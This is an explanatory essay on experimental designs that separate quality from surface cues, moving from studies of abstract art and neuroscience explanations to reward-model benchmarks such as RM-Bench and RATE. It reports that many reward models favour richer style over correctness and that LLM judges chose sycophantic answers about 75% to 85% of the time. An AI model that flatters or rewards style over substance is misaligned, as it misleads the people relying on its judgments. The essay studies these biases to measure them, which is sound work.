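An experimenter can also compare a good picture with a worse one that resembles it, rather than altering the original. Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, used this method to test the familiar complaint that a child could have painted a work of abstract art. They paired 30 works by abstract expressionists such as Mark Rothko and Hans Hofmann with paintings by children, apes, monkeys and elephants. Each pair had to share at least two of four attributes, which Ross (2011) lists as colour, line quality, brushstroke and medium. A pair could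 match in colour and line quality but differ in the kind of paint.

For each pair, 40 psychology students and 32 studio art students said which picture they liked more and which was the better work of art. The first ten pairs had no labels, and the students did not know that children or animals had made any of the paintings. The other 20 pairs had labels such as "artist" and "child", which were correct for ten pairs and swapped for ten.

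Without labels, the psychology students judged the professional painting better 65.5% of the time and the art students 67.5%. The figures for liking were lower, at 56% and 62%, according to the blog post *whats behind abstract art* (2011). Art training made more difference to which painting students liked than to which they judged better.

The psychology students chose the professional work 79% of the time with correct labels and 62.5% of the time with swapped labels. That 16.5-point drop is substantial, though Pacific Standard's *A Chimp Couldn't Have Created That Painting* takes the figures to mean that labels had almost no impact. The students evidently used both the label and the picture, because the rate would have fallen from 79% to 21% if they had judged by the labels alone and would have stayed the same if they had ignored the labels.

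Oddly, correct labels raised the figure far above the unlabelled 65.5%, while swapped labels barely lowered it. In The Wall Street Journal's *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (2018), Winner describes a later study that counts against one possible explanation, that any label helped by revealing that only one of the two painters was an artist. People who knew what the pairs were and had to pick the artist's painting were right only 63% of the time. The labelled pairs always came after the unlabelled ones, so practice may have contributed. The labelled pairs may also have been easier.

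The gap between liking and judging was wider in an eye-tracking experiment with 12 of the pairs. In *What Gaze Fixation and Pupil Dilation Can Tell Us About Perceived Differences*, Alvarez, Winner and colleagues (2015) recorded the choices of 25 students. The students picked the artist's painting 69% of the time for quality but 47% of the time for liking, which was no different from chance. When judging quality, they looked at the artist's painting for 9.2 seconds on average and at the other for 6.7. When deciding which they liked, they looked at both for almost the same time. Everyone answered the liking question first, and some may have assumed the second question called for a different answer. Even so, a developer who collects votes for a preference model should expect "Which do you like?" and "Which is better?" to produce different training data.

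### How much is 67%?

Simkin (2011), in *Abstract art grandmasters score like class D amateurs*, considered the art students' 67% a weak result. In an earlier experiment, people judged a 100-gram weight heavier than a 96-gram one 72% of the time, so the artists' lead over children and animals was harder to perceive than a 4% difference in weight. Simkin also compared the result with chess, where a lead of 200 Elo points wins 77% of games and separates neighbouring classes of player, and concluded that if a gorilla is a novice, the great abstract painters are at best weak amateurs.

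Simkin is right that 67% is a modest success rate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a score difference of 0.7, or about 123 Elo points. But unlike the result of a chess game, this rate depends on how well the judges can see differences in quality, so neither measure can distinguish a small difference from a large one that the judges see poorly.

An average of 67% may also include results that differ widely between pairs. Viewers would average 67% if they picked the artist's work 90% of the time in 20 pairs and 21% of the time in the other ten. Snapper and colleagues found large differences between paintings when they showed people the 60 works one at a time, as Behavioral Scientist's *You Can't Ape It* reports. In that test, 94% of viewers recognised Charles Seliger's *Forest Echoes* as an artist's work, but only 12% did so for Joan Mitchell's *Pastel*.

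If viewers had been guessing who painted *Pastel*, they would have split more evenly. The 12% figure means that nearly all of them followed some misleading cue. More than 150 other people rated the paintings on a range of qualities without knowing that children and animals had made some of them. The artists' works stood out on two qualities, how intentional they looked and how much visual structure they had. Paintings that were easy to identify, like Seliger's, also looked more intentional than difficult ones like Mitchell's. Viewers therefore seem to have relied on visible planning, which usually indicates an artist but badly misled them about Mitchell's work.

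### Children who preferred the other paintings

Nissel, Hawley-Dolan and Winner gave a similar test to children aged 4 to 7 and 8 to 10 in *Can Young Children Distinguish Abstract Expressionist Art From Superficially Similar Works*. There were about 130 children, according to Mental Floss' *Children Can Tell the Difference Between Abstract Art and Kids' Paintings*. They saw 18 pairs of paintings, the first six without labels. Jarrett (2016) reports in *Pre-schoolers can tell abstract expressionist art from similar works by children* that the youngest consistently preferred the paintings by children and animals and also judged them better.

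These children reliably chose the artist's painting less than half the time, so they scored below chance when the artist's work was counted as correct. To do this, they must have been able to tell the two kinds of painting apart, just as adults must to reliably choose the artist's painting more than half the time. Like a person who scores 5 out of 50 on a test keyed to balance, they detected a difference and preferred the option scored as incorrect.

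Testers of preference models should therefore check how far a result lies from 50% in either direction. A reward model that picks the expert's answer in 30% of pairs can distinguish the two kinds of answer, and may have learned to favour something in the weaker ones. A result of 50% could mean that the model can't tell them apart, or that it has opposite preferences in different pairs that cancel out.

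Nissel and colleagues consider their result a reply to museum visitors who say that a Pollock looks like preschool art. The result shows that the two sets of paintings differ visibly, but the difference could be as simple as brighter paint.

### What the matching left in

Alvarez and colleagues checked whether the paintings in their 12 pairs differed in simple visual properties. Average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for the artists' works and 0.56 for the others. Neither this difference nor the differences in contrast were statistically significant. But a test with 12 pairs can easily miss a real difference, and properties that each differ only slightly may separate the sets when combined.

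A classifier can look for such combinations. In 2016 the computer scientist Lior Shamir, with Nissel and Winner, used a program to distinguish artists' paintings from those by children and animals, based on numerical properties of the images. The program was about as accurate as people, according to The Painter's Keys, a newsletter for artists. People had correctly picked the artist's work 63% or 64% of the time. Shamir later applied the approach to Jackson Pollock's drip paintings in *Computer vision profiling and identification of authentic Jackson Pollock drip paintings*, where the program told real Pollocks from fakes in about 96% of cases. The most useful measures were of fractal structure (similar detail at different scales), and others covered texture, entropy and the distribution of light.

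The 2016 result shows that matching by eye left measurable differences between the two sets. A viewer could in principle have reached the human success rate from texture or colour alone, without any sense of the artist's intentions, but the result does not show that viewers did so. The program had learned from labelled examples and the viewers had not, and two judges can be equally accurate but misjudge different paintings. Comparing their errors would help show whether people and program used related cues. It would suggest that they did if the program also took Mitchell's *Pastel* for a child's work.

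A classifier that can tell good art from lookalikes doesn't by itself show that human viewers are responding to something other than skill. Whatever an artist's skill adds to a picture must be visible in the picture, so a good enough program could detect it. The classifier's success casts the most doubt on the human results when it relies on properties unrelated to skill, such as the resolution of the photograph. Before running an experiment, a researcher can train a simple classifier on such properties and replace pairs until it performs at chance. For text, the researcher can do the same with word counts and formatting.

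### Untrained adults and chimpanzees

In *Traces of Intentionality*, Straffon, Perea-García and colleagues (2025) matched human paintings with chimpanzee paintings by measurement. They avoided famous artists so that viewers could not be responding to a master's skill or reputation. The human paintings came from adults without art training, who were told to depict nothing and spent at most two minutes on each. The chimpanzee paintings came from a museum's collection. From 92 candidates, the researchers kept the ten pairs that differed least in entropy (here, how varied the image's pixel values are), brightness and number of basic colours.

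Some differences remained because the adults had used water-based paint and a brush, while the chimpanzees had used oil paint and sometimes their fingers. The researchers therefore made a second version of every picture, with a standard palette and background and a slight blur to hide the texture. Each of 68 people saw either the 20 originals or the 20 standardised versions, one at a time, and said whether a human or an ape had made each painting. They were right 69% of the time overall.

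Standardising multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.62. In the researchers' statistical model, this ratio strictly applies to the chimpanzee paintings, for which the odds fell from 2.92 to 1.81. For the human paintings the ratio was about 0.89. Converting the model's odds to percentages, for a typical viewer and painting, gives these rates of correct answers:

| | Original | Standardised |
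|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee paintings | 74% | 64% |
| Human paintings | 73% | 71% |

The drop seems to occur mostly for the chimpanzee paintings, but the difference between the two drops was not significant (p = 0.14) and may be due to chance.

Another 95 people rated the pictures from 0 to 100. The human paintings scored about 12 points higher for balance and 14 for organisation. Rated complexity differed by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so matching the pictures on entropy and colours seems to have matched their perceived complexity too. Straffon and colleagues conclude that people recognise human work by how its elements are arranged.

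Their ratings of intentionality complicate this. They rated the human originals about 9 points more intentional than the chimpanzee originals, but standardising a chimpanzee painting raised its rating by nearly 14 points, although that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.3 to 27). The filter was meant to remove misleading cues, but it may have added one by brightening colours and softening strokes, which made the pictures look more deliberate. This may also be why people more often mistook standardised chimpanzee paintings for human ones.

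Blurring may also have removed good evidence, because Straffon and colleagues note that it hides brush marks and finger marks, which can be traces of purposeful gestures. The lower accuracy could therefore mean either that viewers had relied on an irrelevant difference in paint or that they had lost part of what makes human painting recognisable. Researchers who match texts face the same risk. Equalising vocabulary between a good essay and a bad one removes a confound if the good writer merely used longer words, but it removes quality if those words were more exact.

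### Why a correct choice need not reflect quality

Straffon and colleagues don't say whether the human paintings were good, and few people would expect much of two-minute paintings by untrained adults. Yet viewers identified them about as well as other viewers had identified works by famous abstract expressionists. The tasks and pictures differed too much for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that the students in Hawley-Dolan and Winner's study may simply have recognised an adult's planning and assumed that the planned picture was better.

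Authorship is a convenient criterion for quality because nobody has to judge the paintings, but an abstract expressionist's canvas differs from a child's in many ways, including planning, motor control, materials and fame. Cutting's experiments with Impressionist paintings suggested that fame can influence even people who do not recognise the picture. Participants in Straffon and colleagues' experiment had probably never seen the amateurs' paintings before, so familiarity cannot explain the 69%.

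When a reward model picks a strong chatbot's answers over a weak chatbot's answers of the same length, it may be judging the content or, like Verhoeven and colleagues' models, recognising a favoured style.

To test whether viewers recognise quality or only a cue that usually accompanies it, such as visible planning, the tester needs pairs in which the better item lacks that cue. An example is a loosely painted Mitchell beside a child's tidy grid of coloured squares. Viewers who rely on visible planning will pick the grid, so those who pick the Mitchell are responding to something else. Showing that they are responding to quality takes many such pairs, with works by many painters.

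## Crossing quality with a surface cue: neuroscience explanations and RM-Bench

When the better item in a pair lacks a misleading cue that the worse item has, the judge's choice shows whether it favors quality or the cue, but not how strongly it responds to each. A factorial design measures both by presenting good and bad items with and without the cue. Deena Weisberg and colleagues used this design in 2008 to test whether irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation more convincing. RM-Bench later crossed the correctness of chatbot answers with their style.

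### Irrelevant neuroscience in good and bad explanations

Weisberg and colleagues used explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints this item with light edits. The good explanation was that people project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also had a version that mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes. The added neuroscience was the same in both and explained nothing.

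People rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. These are the average ratings from 81 novices:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Effect of neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 | +0.89 |
| **Effect of quality** | **1.59** | **0.74** | |

The *main effect* of quality is the average of the two figures in the bottom row, about 1.17 points. The main effect of neuroscience is the average of the two in the last column, about 0.47 points. The *interaction* is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is 0.85 points, which can be calculated either from how much more neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations than good ones (0.89 − 0.04) or from how much smaller the gap between good and bad was with neuroscience (1.59 − 0.74). The novices could tell good explanations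 from bad ones, but irrelevant neuroscience cut the difference in their ratings by about half.

A group of 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class also rated bad explanations higher when the explanations contained neuroscience. A group of 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when neuroscience was included.

Interactions of the same size can therefore arise in different ways, and a researcher has to look at all four condition averages to tell which occurred. Between 2008 and 2022, Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment in class with 887 biology and biochemistry students, using a single finding and a scale from −2 to +2. Good explanations averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while bad ones averaged −0.04 and 0.07. The interaction was 0.66 points, in the same direction as before. But here the gap between good and bad explanations narrowed mainly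 because neuroscience lowered ratings of the good explanation, and its main effect was negative (−0.22).

### What the replications upheld

In the original materials, the explanations with neuroscience were longer than the plain ones. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore crossed length with neuroscience and quality. Other researchers had matched length by padding the plain explanations, which might have made them worse. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins padded some plain explanations but also trimmed some with neuroscience, so that both kinds came in a short and a long version. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones. Length added 0.22 points but didn't account for the effect of neuroscience, which added 0.23.

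In a second experiment, people saw a good and a bad explanation together and either chose the more satisfying one or said the two were equal. They picked the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience and in 72.0% when both did. When only the bad one contained it, the figure fell to 51.7%. Random choice among the three options would have given 33%, so people still showed some sensitivity to quality. The drop came mostly from undergraduates. Online workers' choices did not differ significantly between that condition and the one without neuroscience.

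*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five replications of the part of the 2008 experiment that used bad explanations. When these results were pooled with the original, neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, less than half of the 0.89 in the table above. The replications included no good explanations, so they could not test whether the effect of neuroscience depends on explanation quality.

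In a preregistered online study, Väth and colleagues could test whether neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones. The 430 participants rated explanations of all 18 findings. Good explanations again got higher ratings, and neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The researchers found no reliable interaction between neuroscience and quality, but they could have missed one because they recruited fewer than the 1,000 people they had hoped for. They had also moved the neuroscience into a sentence of its own, which may have made it easier to dismiss. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins had suggested this as the reason neuroscience had little effect in one of their own items. The replications therefore support an effect of quality and an effect of neuroscience on non-experts, but it remains uncertain whether neuroscience helps bad explanations more.

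The evidence for a separate effect of brain images is weaker. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that a picture of a brain made a news article more convincing. Michael and colleagues ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and, after adding the original data, estimated an effect of 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original study. Weisberg's 2008 study, which people sometimes cite as evidence for this effect, did not test images, as Farah and Hook point out in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*.

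### Right and wrong answers in three styles

RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, does not separate quality from style. It typically pairs an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in RewardBench's maths problems, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after a heading. A program that checked only for the box would do well on those pairs.

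In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by taking most of their right and wrong answers from the same model, GPT-4o. Their benchmark has more than 1,300 prompts. For maths and coding, they generated several answers to each prompt and used an answer key or automatic tests to select a right and a wrong one. For general questions, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For safety, the right answer is to refuse a harmful request or to help with a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

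GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly said the experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, putting it above the correct answer.

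Comparing each style of right answer with each style of wrong answer gives a grid of nine accuracies. Here is an invented one, showing how often a reward model scores the right answer higher:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | 68% | 45% | 35% |
| **Right answer: detailed** | 88% | 72% | 55% |
| **Right answer: formatted** | 94% | 82% | 70% |

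- **Easy accuracy** averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the richer style: (88 + 94 + 82) / 3 = 88%.
- **Normal accuracy** averages the diagonal, where the styles match: (68 + 72 + 70) / 3 = 70%.
- **Hard accuracy** averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style: (45 + 35 + 55) / 3 = 45%.

A model that only counted words would score close to 100% on easy accuracy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard. A model that ignored style would have roughly the same accuracy on all three. The invented model responds to both correctness and style, and its hard accuracy is below 50% because style slightly outweighs correctness.

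The logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough way to compare the two influences. Reversing it turns an accuracy into the difference in score that would produce it. With *E*, *N* and *H* for easy, normal and hard accuracy as proportions:

$$\text{correctness} = \ln\frac{N}{1-N} \qquad\qquad \text{style} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{E}{1-E} - \ln\frac{H}{1-H}\right)$$

In the invented grid, correctness is worth 0.8 points and style 1.1. These figures are approximate because each accuracy combines prompts that vary in difficulty and in the size of the style difference.

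### From below chance to above 90%

In 2024 the model with the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Hard accuracy averaged about 46% across the top 20 models. Liu, Yao and colleagues concluded that many reward models are closer to style preference models. That fits the results on hard pairs, but most of the 20 were right on about 65% to 75% of pairs with matching styles, so they could detect errors even though a richer style often outweighed them.

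| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B (2024) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
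| Gemma 2 9B reward model, before reweighting (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| The same model, after reweighting (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

BTRM Qwen2 and SOLAR have nearly the same overall accuracy (64.9% and 64.8%) but respond to style in opposite ways. SOLAR does better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it must favour the plainer answer. High accuracy on hard pairs can therefore reflect a bias towards short or unformatted answers.

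The best scores are now far above chance. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million pairs of answers and used people and LLM judges to filter and correct them. Their best reward model gets 93.5% of hard pairs right, while *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists seven older reward models with hard accuracies between 42% and 63%. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, still described the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias. Most of the improvement over the 2024 leader came from better detection of errors, which rose from 1.1 to 3.4 points, while the influence of style fell by about half. But style still influences the smallest model in the series, which has 0.6 billion parameters, nearly as much as it influenced the 2024 leader.

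Wang and colleagues improved hard accuracy differently, by reweighting the training data. They estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's errors on easy, normal and hard pairs, then chose weights to improve performance on hard pairs, accepting worse performance on easy ones. Hard accuracy rose by 14 points, easy accuracy fell by 14 and normal accuracy barely changed. The model relied less on style but became no better at detecting errors. Since they used RM-Bench to choose the weights, the gain there is not independent evidence. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

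RM-Bench also has confounds. In the general questions, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so a model that favours longer answers is at a disadvantage even when the styles supposedly match. For harmful requests, the wrong answers come from a different language model, so a reward model could again tell the answers apart by recognising their author. The benchmark covers only length and formatting, so it does not measure other biases, such as the strong preference for code without any explanation that Liu, Yao and colleagues found in one reward model.

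### Same content or same length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) separates content from length with two kinds of edited answer. In the first, GPT-4o-mini changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. In the second, it changes the content but keeps the length about the same, for example by removing details or substituting other information. A classifier then checks whether the edits preserved or changed the meaning as intended. About 99% of the edits passed, so either the editing was very reliable or the check was lenient.

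To diagnose length bias, the researchers took pairs of answers, changed the length of one answer at a time, and checked whether a reward model's ranking of the two reversed. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of these changes reversed the ranking, as they did for 47% of 49,861 pairs. They had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so the 47% doesn't estimate the rate in preference data generally.

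They then retrained a reward model on edited answers. When people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed only 25% of the time and the retrained one 49%. The bias towards length had mostly gone, but 49% is no better than guessing. Average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 49% before retraining and 51% after. There is some evidence that the retrained model could still judge content. After adjustment for length, a chatbot trained with it won 37% of comparisons against a reference chatbot, while one trained with the original reward model won 19%.

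### Why the fourth combination matters

Starting from one answer, a tester can change only its length or only its content. Together with the original, these edits give three of the four combinations in a two-by-two design. Two invented judges show why the fourth is necessary:

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long and correct | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Short and wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 |
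| Long and wrong | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Based on the first three answers, both judges seem to add 0.8 points for correctness and 0.8 for length. The long wrong answer shows that Judge B stops responding to correctness when an answer is long. A single matched pair would be even less informative, because two short answers would show that Judge B detects errors, but two long ones would suggest that it cannot.

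Choices can also show an interaction when the underlying scores have none. Suppose a judge always adds one point for a cue, and only the worse answer has it. If the better answer leads by four points on quality, the cue lowers its chance of winning from 98% to 95%. If it leads by half a point, its chance falls from 62% to 38%. The cue seems to matter only when the difference in quality is hard to see, although its weight never changes. Testers should therefore compare scores as well as choices when a model provides them. A commentary published by KNKX (2013) similarly suggests that brain images may sway people when they lack a more reliable way to judge research.

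Crossing quality with a cue requires a quality criterion that stays valid when the cue changes. Correctness usually meets this requirement, since a wrong sum is still wrong after someone adds headings. But shortening a flawed proof can remove the step that contains the error, so the tester has to recheck the answer after rewriting it. Helpfulness is less reliable. A detailed answer with one minor mistake may be more useful than a correct sentence that leaves out most of what the reader needs, so it is unclear which should win a hard pair. In literary writing, style is often part of quality, so changing the style may change which text is better.

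## Rewriting one attribute at a time: tests of language reward models

A test that varies correctness and style independently requires an answer key, which most chatbot requests don't have. A tester who only wants to know whether a reward model responds to friendliness, jargon or length doesn't need a key and can take existing answers and change only that attribute. Language models have made this cheap. In *RATE* (2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues spent about $60 on having GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They told it to change one attribute, such as length or negativity, and nothing else.

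### Why one rewrite is not enough

Even when asked to change only one attribute, GPT-4o changes others. It nearly always corrects typos and tends to tidy the formatting. Sometimes it makes larger changes. In one case, a chatbot had asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o replaced it with an explanation of the service Task Rabbit. The new reply scored higher, but it also answered the question, which the original had not.

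Such changes can reverse a result. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for a friendly tone and 2 points for text without typos. Suppose also that the friendly answers in the test set are full of typos, the neutral ones have none, and the rewriting model always corrects typos.

| Original answer | Original score | After one rewrite (tone reversed) | After two rewrites (tone restored) | Effect of friendliness, original against rewrite | Effect of friendliness, rewrite against second rewrite |
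|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with typos | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 | 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5 |
| Neutral, clean | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5 | 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5 |
| **Average** | | | | **−0.5** | **+0.5** |

Comparing originals with rewrites suggests that friendliness lowers the score by half a point, when it actually raises it by half a point. Comparing the average scores of friendly and neutral originals, without rewriting, gives an even worse estimate of −1.5 points. The error in the first estimate would have cancelled out if both kinds of answer had contained equally many typos, because the corrections made in rewriting would have counted against friendliness in half the comparisons and in its favour in the other half. The error would not cancel this way if the tester rewrote in only one direction.

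RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, uses the last column. Write *y*⁻ for a version of answer *y* with the attribute removed and *y*⁻⁺ for a version of *y*⁻ with the attribute put back, and use *y*⁺ and *y*⁺⁻ in the same way for answers that started without it. If *R* is the reward model's score, the effect for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(y^{-+}) - R(y^{-}) & \text{if } y \text{ had the attribute} \\ R(y^{+}) - R(y^{+-}) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

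GPT-4o has rewritten both texts in each comparison, so both have its corrections and polish. Averaging δ over all the answers gives the overall effect. Reber and colleagues also average it separately for answers that started with the attribute and those that started without it, since making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower its reward more than making an unhelpful one helpful raises it. In the Task Rabbit case, the second rewrite still explained the service. The apparent effect of positive sentiment fell from 0.031 to 0.014 on that reward model's scale.

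### What RATE assumes

The researchers prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when making a text negative as when making it positive. This is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. The estimate would then include the effect of the facts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also found a difference between directions. GPT-5-mini graded ordinary rewrites at 9.4 out of 10 when they added a feature and 8.0 when they removed one. The lower grade might only mean that some of the feature remained, though, which is a different fault from accidental changes.

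The second assumption is that accidental changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Suppose friendliness adds 0.5 points to an answer with typos, and fixing the typos adds 2 points to a neutral answer but 3 to a friendly one. RATE then estimates the effect of friendliness at 1.5 points, which is correct for answers without typos but three times too high for the originals.

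The researchers checked RATE on an attribute that should not affect a film review's score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, fixing the typos, and it scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the simpler estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, and RATE stayed near zero. In a second check, they used a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative and should not be affected by their length. RATE's estimate again barely changed as they increased the correlation between length and positivity in the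 test data.

For leading reward models of the time, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than comparing unrewritten answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may come mainly from poor measurement. That seems too strong as a general claim because they tested few reward models, but their results are a good reason to distrust bias estimates based on correlations.

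RATE averages scores, so random changes from rewording tend to cancel. They don't cancel when a test counts changed decisions. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model they tested changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Kim, Oh and Lee diagnosed length bias by counting reversed rankings, so rewording may have caused some of those reversals too.

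### Five attributes, one hundred questions each

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test five attributes common in chatbot prose: length, structure (lists instead of paragraphs), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each attribute. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is plainly a poor one. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the attribute, and then rewrote that version to weaken it. The two rewrites formed the pair.

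Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were online workers for every attribute except vagueness. Those questions needed expertise, so the researchers judged them. This is a weakness, because the researchers knew what they were testing.

The study reports two measures. Let Δ*sᵢ* be the score of the version with more of the attribute minus the score of the version with less, in pair *i* of *N*. Let *mᵢ* be 1 if Δ*sᵢ* is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let *hᵢ* be 1 if most people preferred the version with more of the attribute and 0 otherwise. Then

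$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the altered version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on every pair. If people prefer the version with jargon in 50 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

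The results below are averages for four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons.

| Attribute | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below about 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

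The limit for length follows from the other figures and the overall average of 39.4%. The reward models have an extreme preference for lists, which people share, but they penalize jargon and vagueness less than people do. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded) differed from people most on length and vagueness. Unlike the reward models, they also picked the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

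Miscalibration depends on how lopsided the choices are. People and reward models both chose the structured version in about nine pairs out of ten, so they would disagree on only about 19% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. The observed 12.6% is lower, but not much lower. For jargon, unrelated choices would produce about 49% disagreement, so the reward models did no better than chance at predicting which jargon-filled answers people would accept.

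Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 of the comparisons used for training. When only one of the two answers was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of an attribute had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. People slightly favoured answers with jargon in the training data, where jargon probably went along with expertise, but chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time when the rest of the answer stayed the same. A reward model trained on the first kind of data could easily learn to give jargon higher scores. This evidence is still correlational, and proving that the imbalance causes the bias would take a reward model trained on data without it.

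### People as the yardstick

The researchers compare a reward model's skew with people's rather than with 50%, because the model stands in for human preference. But the human judgments are less reliable for some attributes. The study scores agreement among its three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Average agreement was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%, or a little less if they could also choose "tie". On these two attributes, the raters showed no sign of agreeing about which particular pairs favoured the altered version, and no model could have matched their majority votes very closely. The skew figures are more trustworthy here, because they only require people to lean one way on average.

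A more serious problem is that the study can show when a model exaggerates a human bias, but not when it has the bias to the same degree as people. Suppose 70% of people prefer the flattering version of an answer. A reward model that scores that version higher 70% of the time then counts as unbiased, and training it to ignore flattery would make its measured performance worse. The study also tested only mild flattery, because the instruction told GPT-4o not to overdo it.

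In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) prove for a simple model of judges' scores that when a panel of LLM judges replaces people, agreement among the judges can't reveal whether they are responding to quality or to a shared preference for, say, length. They therefore have the panel score both originals and rewrites, and give less weight to combinations of judges whose scores change when a rewrite alters only surface features. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, this method reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier method.

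### When the edit changes quality

One objection to these tests is that some of the edits make the answer better or worse. The clearest case is vagueness, where Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers vaguer by touching on many aspects "without providing enough detail about them", and less vague by going deeper into one aspect. The two versions differ in quality by design, so the test does not isolate a surface feature.

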